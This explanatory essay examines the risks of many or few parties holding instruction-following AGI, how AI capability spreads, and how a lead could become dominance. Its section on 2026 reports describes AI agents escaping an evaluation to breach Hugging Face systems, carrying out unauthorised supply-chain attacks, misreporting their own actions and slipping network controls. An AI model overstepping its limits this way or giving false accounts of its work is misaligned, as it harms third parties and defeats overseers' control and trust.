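# Many Hands on Advanced AI: How Human-Controlled AGI Spreads, Collides and Concentrates Power

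## What it means for several people to control advanced AI

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly dealt with whether people can make very capable AI systems do what their owners want. If they can, a separate problem arises when several people, firms or states each own a system that is at least as capable as skilled people and reliably carries out orders. What the systems do then depends on what their owners want and how the owners behave towards each other. The owners may trade, race, threaten, attack, or join forces against everyone else. Writers on the subject fear that if too many parties own such systems, one of them may eventually use its system to do catastrophic harm, and that if too few do, a small group may be able to rule everyone else without their consent.

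In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio separates the technical problem of controlling AI from the political problem of coordinating people. He argues that even if somebody knew how to control an AI system far smarter than people, the world would still lack institutions to stop humans from using its power against other humans. He adds that if humanity coordinated perfectly, it could refrain from building anything that might escape control, so solving the control problem would no longer be strictly necessary.

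### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all mental work. Bengio defines it similarly, by what a system can achieve rather than how it works, and excludes tasks that need physical action. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition.

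Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that an AI system could threaten human survival with only some of the abilities covered by Bostrom's concept of superintelligence, so they do not start from that concept. Such a system might outdo the world's scientists and engineers combined, copy itself faster than people can respond, or talk nations into ceding control of their resources.

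Instruction-following AI tries to do what its owner orders, whatever the owner's aims. Many authors call such a system "intent-aligned". It would work on a new pathogen as readily as on a vaccine if its owner asked. A "value-aligned" system would act on its own good values and refuse to make the pathogen no matter who asked. Commercial systems in 2026 fall between the two, since their developers train them to refuse certain requests from customers. But the developer decides which requests the system refuses, and can change that decision.

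A holder is the person, firm or state whose orders a given AI system follows. An institution counts as one holder only while it acts as one. Critch and Krueger treat a firm or government as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open how to tell whether it is. A board that splits over what to order in effect becomes several would-be holders of the same system.

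### One or many humans, one or many AI systems

Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI, and they sort the possibilities by counting the humans and then the AI systems.

- *Single/single*: one human directs one AI system. Their everyday comparison is a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice needs a rough idea of how Bob works, a way to get her wishes across to him, and the power to revoke his building access or fire him if things go wrong.
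- *Single/multi*: one human directs many AI systems. A hospital can cope when one doctor stays at home sick, but not when all of them do so on the same day. In the same way, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each machine in a fleet may be dangerous when the owner applies it to all of them at once.
- *Multi/single*: many humans direct one AI system. The directors of a company may disagree about its priorities while sharing one chief executive, who has to find a plan that addresses everyone's concerns somewhat. Otherwise the company may stall or break up.
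- *Multi/multi*: many humans direct many AI systems. Rival investors on a stock exchange each run their own trading programs. On 6 May 2010 the interaction of such programs produced the "flash crash", a sudden collapse in American share prices. Nothing in Critch and Krueger's account of it depends on a program disobeying its owner.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) counts AI systems as separate when each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware and communicates far more internally than with other systems. A world with several AGI holders is "multi/multi", meaning that several human stakeholders delegate to several AI systems. Most of the technical safety research the paper surveyed dealt with "single/single" delegation, in which one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system.

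Critch and Krueger regard success at single/single delegation, in which one human delegates to one AI system, as a prerequisite for everything else, but they do not expect that arrangement to last. Once one party can direct a powerful system, outsiders will want to own it or share control of it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. The creators also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival research groups that have seen what the system can do have reasons to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will probably push towards many humans and many systems.

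Technical progress can therefore do harm as well as good. Suppose a breakthrough lets developers release several AI systems, each faithful to a different customer. The engineers have worked out how each system should treat its own customer, but nobody has worked out what the systems and customers will do to one another. If the systems are powerful enough together, the resulting errors could be very large. The breakthrough might also make competing institutions more willing to deploy their systems, which would speed up a race between them. The word "alignment" also becomes ambiguous. It could mean that each system serves its own customer, or that all the systems together produce something the customers can accept, and the first can be true without the second.

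Perhaps ordinary politics would handle the rest. Critch and Krueger support that hopeful view with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals that governments signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They support the gloomy view with the flash crash and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. They do not choose between the two views, but recommend preparing for the worse one. The ozone precedent is reassuring only if governments have years to negotiate, which depends on how fast AGI spreads.

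### Too many holders: Herd's argument

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024) describes one way a multi/multi world could go wrong. Herd works on methods for aligning early AGI, and here he supposes that such methods succeed.

Herd starts by predicting that the first AGIs will take orders, because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. He also thinks that instruction-following is technically easier to achieve than good values and lets developers correct their mistakes as they go. Even if that technical case is weak, it gives the people in charge an excuse to do what they already wanted. One reader added that good values do not last in a model whose parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain it to serve their own intent without much loss of ability.

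Next, the first holder probably fails to stop others from following. That would take a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Herd expects AI to improve slowly enough that an early AGI would have no miraculous weapon for this. It would have to hack into rival projects' software, sabotage the projects, and then monitor the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve to try.

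AGI then spreads, and so does the capacity for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. Eventually some holder orders an attack. In Herd's scenario, the holder tells the AGI to hide, build self-copying factories, use them to become more intelligent, and keep developing weapons until one works at a level of violence the holder will accept. If a factory is too easy to find, the AGI can build underground or away from Earth. Herd compares the holders' position to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. With only one round, nobody can punish a betrayal later.

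The last step is disaster, meaning extinction or a permanent dystopia. Herd thinks the worst holder is the most likely to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and may hold off while someone more ruthless gives the order. He therefore expects the winner to be worse than a holder picked at random.

The story depends heavily on the claim that whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd supports it by listing possible attacks, such as faked messages that set off nuclear launches, and by remarking that explosions are easier to cause by surprise than to stop. He does not estimate how well defenders with their own AGIs would do. The story also assumes that the first holder leaves its rivals alone, which is doubtful. Herd himself wrote that it would be naive to expect a government not to seize world-changing power while it could, and one reader objected that a winning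 first attack would itself be a pivotal act.

After discussion with readers, Herd revised the argument in two places. He now thought that the world could survive a handful of superintelligent systems under the control of a few governments, "but not indefinitely", unless the systems found ways to coordinate that no human had yet thought of. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine participants. In the second and deeper change, he came to see the danger of letting AGI spread as so obvious that its first holders would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at some risk. Herd hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI development, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to bring other governments along. He returned in March 2025 to the question of which governments or firms would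 be in that position.

With that second revision, Herd's best hope for avoiding too many holders is that a very small group takes control of the technology and uses it well.

### Too few holders: Friederich's argument

In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich gives reasons to distrust such a group. An intent-aligned AGI always tries to do what its operators want. If it is also far more intelligent than any human, it gives them great power. A monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems might confer more power than any present technology, including nuclear weapons.

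Friederich describes three ways in which operators could misuse that power. They could use AGI as a weapon more versatile and better targeted than a nuclear arsenal. They could build a lasting totalitarian state, using automated surveillance to remove opponents at home and military superiority to remove enemies abroad. More speculatively, research into longer life might spare the dictator the succession problems that have often destabilised dictatorships. Finally, a ruler could give the AGI more and more freedom to deal with threats, until the AGI held the power and the ruler could not take it back.

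Friederich calls each of these scenarios extremely speculative. He bases his case on how long the danger lasts, using Bostrom's distinction between the risks of a transition and the risks of a lasting state of affairs. AGI that might escape human control is mostly a transition risk. The risk may be very high at first, but it falls close to zero once developers learn to make AGI obey and actually do so. Obedient AGI, however, is dangerous for as long as it exists. Its first operators may be benevolent, but power may change them, and other people will eventually replace them. He concludes that somebody would almost certainly exploit the power catastrophically at some point.

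Friederich doubts that the usual remedies would work. A democracy could restrict AGI to elected leaders and set rules for its use, but an AGI that puts its operator's wishes first would not resist a leader who broke the rules. He compares it to a police force that follows the leader rather than the law. Several operators might keep one another in check, but he doubts that such a balance would last. Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, and everyone can see when someone crosses it, whereas an AGI could do its damage through covert acts that its holder denies.

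Friederich himself proposes giving up intent alignment as the goal. Liberal democracies would instead develop AGI to be more like a constitutional court or a university system, independent enough to resist any individual who tried to capture it. Friederich acknowledges that an AGI able to refuse a would-be dictator needs goals of its own, and that those goals might be catastrophically at odds with human welfare.

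A toy calculation shows how the two arguments bear on each other. Let *h* be the chance that any one holder, in any one year, does something catastrophic with its AI. Let *N* be the number of holders and *T* the number of years, and treat every holder and every year as independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *h*)^(*N* × *T*).

If *h*, the yearly risk per holder, is 0.1% (a figure chosen only for illustration), nine holders run a 36% risk over 50 years, and a thousand holders run a 63% risk in a single year. Herd worries that *N*, the number of holders, will grow. Friederich worries that *T*, the length of time, has no end, so even a single holder is not safe forever, although with the same *h* that holder's risk over 50 years would be only 5%.

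Fewer holders look much better on those numbers, but *h* probably changes with *N*. A holder whom nobody can check may be far more likely to abuse its position. If *h* rises to 1% for a sole holder, the risk over 50 years is 39%, slightly worse than with nine holders. Rivals may lower *h* by restraining a holder, or raise it by frightening the holder into striking first. Much of the disagreement about how many parties should hold AGI is about which of these effects is larger.

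### How well AI obeyed in 2026

Herd assumes that AGI follows orders, and Friederich asks what happens if it does. The most capable systems of 2026 follow orders only in part. In July, agents built by the AI company OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved.

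The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation before the model's public release. Eastern Eye reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it identified an action as outside its permitted scope but went ahead, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised a simulation, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would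 happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI planned to release the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company wants a model that persists with hard work despite obstacles, but has trouble getting that persistence without also getting a model that oversteps its limits.

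Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September involving a different, unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agent offline during training, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

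In the Hugging Face break-in, at least, the agents were trying to finish the work OpenAI had given them, but they disregarded its limits. That is a serious failure for a holder who wants careful work, and it would be dangerous among rival holders, because the victim of an attack nobody ordered could easily think someone had ordered it. But it would do much less to stop a holder who wants an attack and does not mind how far it goes. Friederich similarly notes that alignment probably does not have to be perfect for his scenarios to become realistic. What several holders would do with AGI still depends on whether they can control it well enough, and developers may never get such systems to stay reliably within their orders. However, the systems would not have to obey fully, only well enough to be worth using against someone.

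## How the ability to build and run AGI spreads

Herd's route to disaster requires the number of AGI holders to grow, and governments have years to negotiate only if that number grows slowly. A newcomer can become a holder by learning to build a capable system or by obtaining one that somebody else built. A newcomer that can only run a system falls behind as its rivals improve theirs, while one that can build its own may keep up.

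The evidence comes from the AI models of the past few years. It applies to AGI only if developers build AGI in much the same way, by training a model on a large body of data for months with specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". The file is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

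### Independent replication

A newcomer that does all the work itself gains the most: a model, people who understand it, and the means to build the next one. It also pays the most, especially for compute, the computing power that AI work uses up. The final training run is only part of that bill. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

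Developers can build a system more easily when they know somebody else has succeeded. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

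Even a newcomer that knows exactly what to do needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. Working out what to do can also take a lot of compute. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the largest past advances, and could not just scale them up from small versions.

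Replicating an existing AI capability gets cheaper every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. The cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year.

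If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by *g*^*t*. The time it takes to fall by a factor *F* is therefore

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g*.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. The best-known one, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on one numerical scale. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. "Higher" could plausibly mean a sixfold fall a year.

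A much larger estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training. It draws a line through the models that used the least compute for their ability at the time, and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year.

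| Yearly fall in compute (*g*) | Basis | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 4.2 |
| 6 | illustrative, for the higher estimates of Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 16 | low end of MIRI's range | 1.7 |
| 60 | high end of MIRI's range | 1.1 |

Better chips shorten these times. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the 4.2 years in the first row would fall to 3.2.

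The 60-fold figure is probably too high for general ability. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, which is not counted in training compute. However, a critic who raised such points in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post accepted that they do not affect the pre-training part of the analysis. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such estimates, including the lower ones, rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

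By this arithmetic, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to reach the leader's present ability at *g* = 3, and nearly seven months at *g* = 60. Many Chinese companies have roughly a tenth of the leader's compute, yet their best models have trailed by months. Either the high estimates of *g* are closer to the truth, or these companies also benefit from the leaders' methods, staff or models.

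### Published methods and staff who move

A developer that uses a published method, or hires someone who knows what worked at their previous employer, avoids some failed experiments. It still has to get the chips and run the training.

Leading companies have largely stopped publishing how they build their models. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Higher pay at some companies slows the spread to those that pay less. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

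Epoch AI doubts that copied methods come close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leaders also copy their poorer rivals, by reading what they publish and hiring their researchers. Two of those rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so any copying they have done has not removed the need for their own research.

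### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, in the loose sense of the term, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer gets much of the stronger model's ability without having its weights or repeating the research. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

Distilling a model takes a modest amount of data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained matters more. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%.

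Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. Savings on a narrow skill can be much larger, though a model distilled for good test scores may do worse elsewhere. Distillation also cannot replace the stage in which a model learns from its own trial and error, which many reasoning abilities seem to require. It also depends on the leader selling access, so a company could make its strongest model hard to distil by keeping it for itself or for chosen customers, but it would lose sales.

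Moonshot's Kimi K3 may show these limits. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's ability to attack software. It did better than earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

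### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the leading developer's model with all its capabilities, without paying to train it. The developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used or block requests to it. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and the weights alone do not provide the training data, code or experience needed to build a successor.

The possible thieves listed by Pilz and colleagues, including competitors, states and major terrorist groups, differ greatly in skill. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security for model weights, each based on the attackers it should probably stop. Level 1 is for amateurs, level 2 for professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 for criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 is for routine operations by the most capable states,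 and level 5 for those states' highest-priority operations.

Security therefore affects who the next holder is as well as when one appears. A company at level 3 may keep its weights from criminals and still lose them to a foreign intelligence service, so theft could add a few powerful states to the list of holders long before it added anyone else. It is hard to tell how much security has slowed the spread so far, because victims may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it.

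### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can immediately get the model and alter it, including by retraining it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best AI from at most a year earlier, so individuals as well as firms can use published weights.

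The main thing that slows spread through open release is developers' choice to keep their models closed, and developers change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for open release in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first. Baidu moved from closed to open release and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. A few such decisions could considerably increase or reduce spread by this route.

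The easiest form of spread to measure is the delay before an open model matches a closed one, which varied in early cases. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta's Llama-3-405B eventually did. DeepSeek-R1 came four months after the first version of o1 but did not fully match it.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or about 7 points. The individual scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. The gap also looks larger in points than in months. Epoch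 compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because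 it used only a few of them, and it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

Later results are at the upper end of that range. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on its index of cyber ability, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. In September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the results do not show that the lag is growing.

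The true lag in general ability may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it somewhat, because testers often run the open-weight models through outside hosts, which may run them badly.

All these figures also measure how long ago the leaders had what open-weight models have now. How long open-weight models will take to reach what the leaders have today is a separate question, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. AISI likewise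 warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April.

A delay of months is short for negotiating a treaty, but it may be long enough for a leader to use its advantage.

### Rented and smuggled chips

A receiver of chips still has to train a model on them, or download or steal one to run. It keeps control of chips that it smuggles in, but it has to get enough of them past customs to be useful. Renting chips over the internet gives it access at once, but the owner can cut that access off.

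The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It is hard to tell how much difference this has made, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It expects export controls to help keep the gap in ability between American and Chinese AI from narrowing much for two or three years. But it thinks that the gap in compute has not grown much so far, and that the gap in ability has therefore stayed roughly constant. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from producing good models, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) describes how open-weight models became central to Chinese AI development after 2022.

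Renting computing capacity was long a gap in American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, had advised that its rules did not cover capacity sold as a service, because nothing was shipped to the customer. On 16 November 2026 it filed a rule to close the gap, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision, under which a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

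Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It applies when a data centre trains a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Because BIS sees a risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will pass chips on, chips bound for those countries now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned companies.

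By a rough calculation, a restricted company that rents 750 H100s, just below the threshold, could still train a model at the level of early 2025, but not one like the leaders' best. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the 750 chips together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training DeepSeek-R1 would then take about five months, and training GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take seven years. As training becomes more efficient, the same number of chips will be able to train more capable models each year.

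Neither the rule's effect nor the size of the problem is known yet. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for the computing power involved. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

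The same rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for exporting the weights of certain advanced models. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so little changed in practice.

### Why the richest holders can stay ahead

Falling costs also help those who already lead. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* of a model as a function of the money *i* that its developer invests in training compute:

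*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

The inner function *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

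If training becomes ten times more efficient, a small group with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $10 million. A company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion, a model nobody had before. The small group gains an ability that may be dangerous, but the company stays ahead.

Leaders have also widened the gap by spending more. Pilz and colleagues cite OpenAI, which spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders cannot keep raising spending like this forever. The gap also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Leaders then have nothing to gain from further efficiency, while everyone else catches up. In direct contests such as share trading, however, even a slight lead can be worth a lot.

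The dangers of too many parties having AGI and of too few having it can therefore grow at the same time. The access effect brings more parties to a dangerous level of capability, while the performance effect helps keep a few far ahead of everyone else.

Even if every holder had the same model, those with more chips could run more copies. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At $46 each, a group with $1 million could pay for about 22,000 attempts with GLM-5.2, and a government with $1 billion for about 22 million. Pilz and colleagues expect large holders to be able to use their extra copies for defence even after their models are no longer better than others'. Large holders could also use those copies for attack or research.

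### The case for and against open release

Open release is the only channel in which a developer deliberately gives up control, and some people consider that a good thing. A business or hospital that has downloaded a model can run it privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine it, and AISI does some of its safety research on open weights.

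Open release also creates competition. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's rankings are skewed, since most people who use Claude, for instance, probably don't go through OpenRouter. But the open models are good enough to be alternatives. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. For anyone who shares Friederich's fear of a near-monopoly on AGI, this competition is a serious argument for open release. A government or company that depends on two or three suppliers has to accept their terms, and open weights give it another option.

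Supporters add that defenders need good models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital needs longer.

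The argument against release is that it gives the model to everyone, including the worst possible user, and cannot be undone. The safeguards on recent models have been weak even without tampering. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. How much damage malicious users could do depends on how well others can defend themselves.

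Both sides can be right about different models. If a model adds little to what an attacker can already do, releasing it has real benefits and adds little danger. But lower prices and a choice of suppliers would not justify releasing a model that could help a small group kill very large numbers of people. The argument about monopoly is also weaker for AGI than for today's models, because a holder with a thousand times more chips can run a thousand times more copies of the same downloaded file. Open release would protect people from a dominant holder only if chips were also widely spread, which export controls are meant to prevent for some countries.

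## How a lead can become lasting dominance

A rival that trails by a few months will soon have whatever the leader has now. That protects the rival only if the leader cannot use those months to make its lead permanent.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner overrule everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, defines it in *AGI and World Government* (2026) as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A country can have a powerful weapon before anyone else and still lack this advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The first holder of AGI would likewise need something like Herd's pivotal act. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current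 path?* lists military power, cyberattacks, persuasion and enough money to buy out the competition as possible means, but nobody knows how much of any of these a winner would need.

In the usual account, the leader starts by having its AI do AI research, so that its systems improve faster than its rivals'. It then applies the better systems to other technology and to industry, and finally turns the results into military or economic strength that nobody can match. Forethought imagines a project that automates over 99% of the economy, quickly builds an army, disarms the other powers without bloodshed and blocks their access to resources in space. It calls these examples speculative. Most of the quantitative work is about the first step, AI research.

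### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *d* months. The leader's capability is then

2^(*L*/*d*)

times its rival's. A four-month lead is worth a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month.

This requires a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, and test scores cannot because their zero points are arbitrary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines capability as *e* raised to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161 ten months later, so capability rose 60,000-fold by this definition. Claude Fable 5 is not 60,000 times as powerful as GPT-5 in any ordinary sense, but the choice of scale does not affect the paper's conclusions.

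A more useful measure is how much work a given set of chips can do. By this measure, software has doubled if the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of the same quality, or can run better workers that produce as much as twice the number of old ones would. A leader whose software is 16 times ahead gets the work of 16 million AI workers from chips that give its rival the work of one million. If it also has ten times the chips, it has 160 times the AI labour. The software lead does not give it 16 times the factories, soldiers or money, and extra labour may achieve little on a project that is waiting for a clinical trial. A small ratio can also understate the lead, because the leader's system may be able to do something the rival's cannot do at all.

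The formula also treats *L*, the lead in months, as fixed while *d*, the doubling time, falls. If the leader's research and its rivals' catching up both speed up by the same factor, *L* and *d* shrink together and their ratio stays the same. A lead becomes more valuable only if catching up speeds up less than research does. That could happen if the leader's best researcher were a model it kept to itself, since rivals couldn't hire it or train on its answers.

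### When AI research feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

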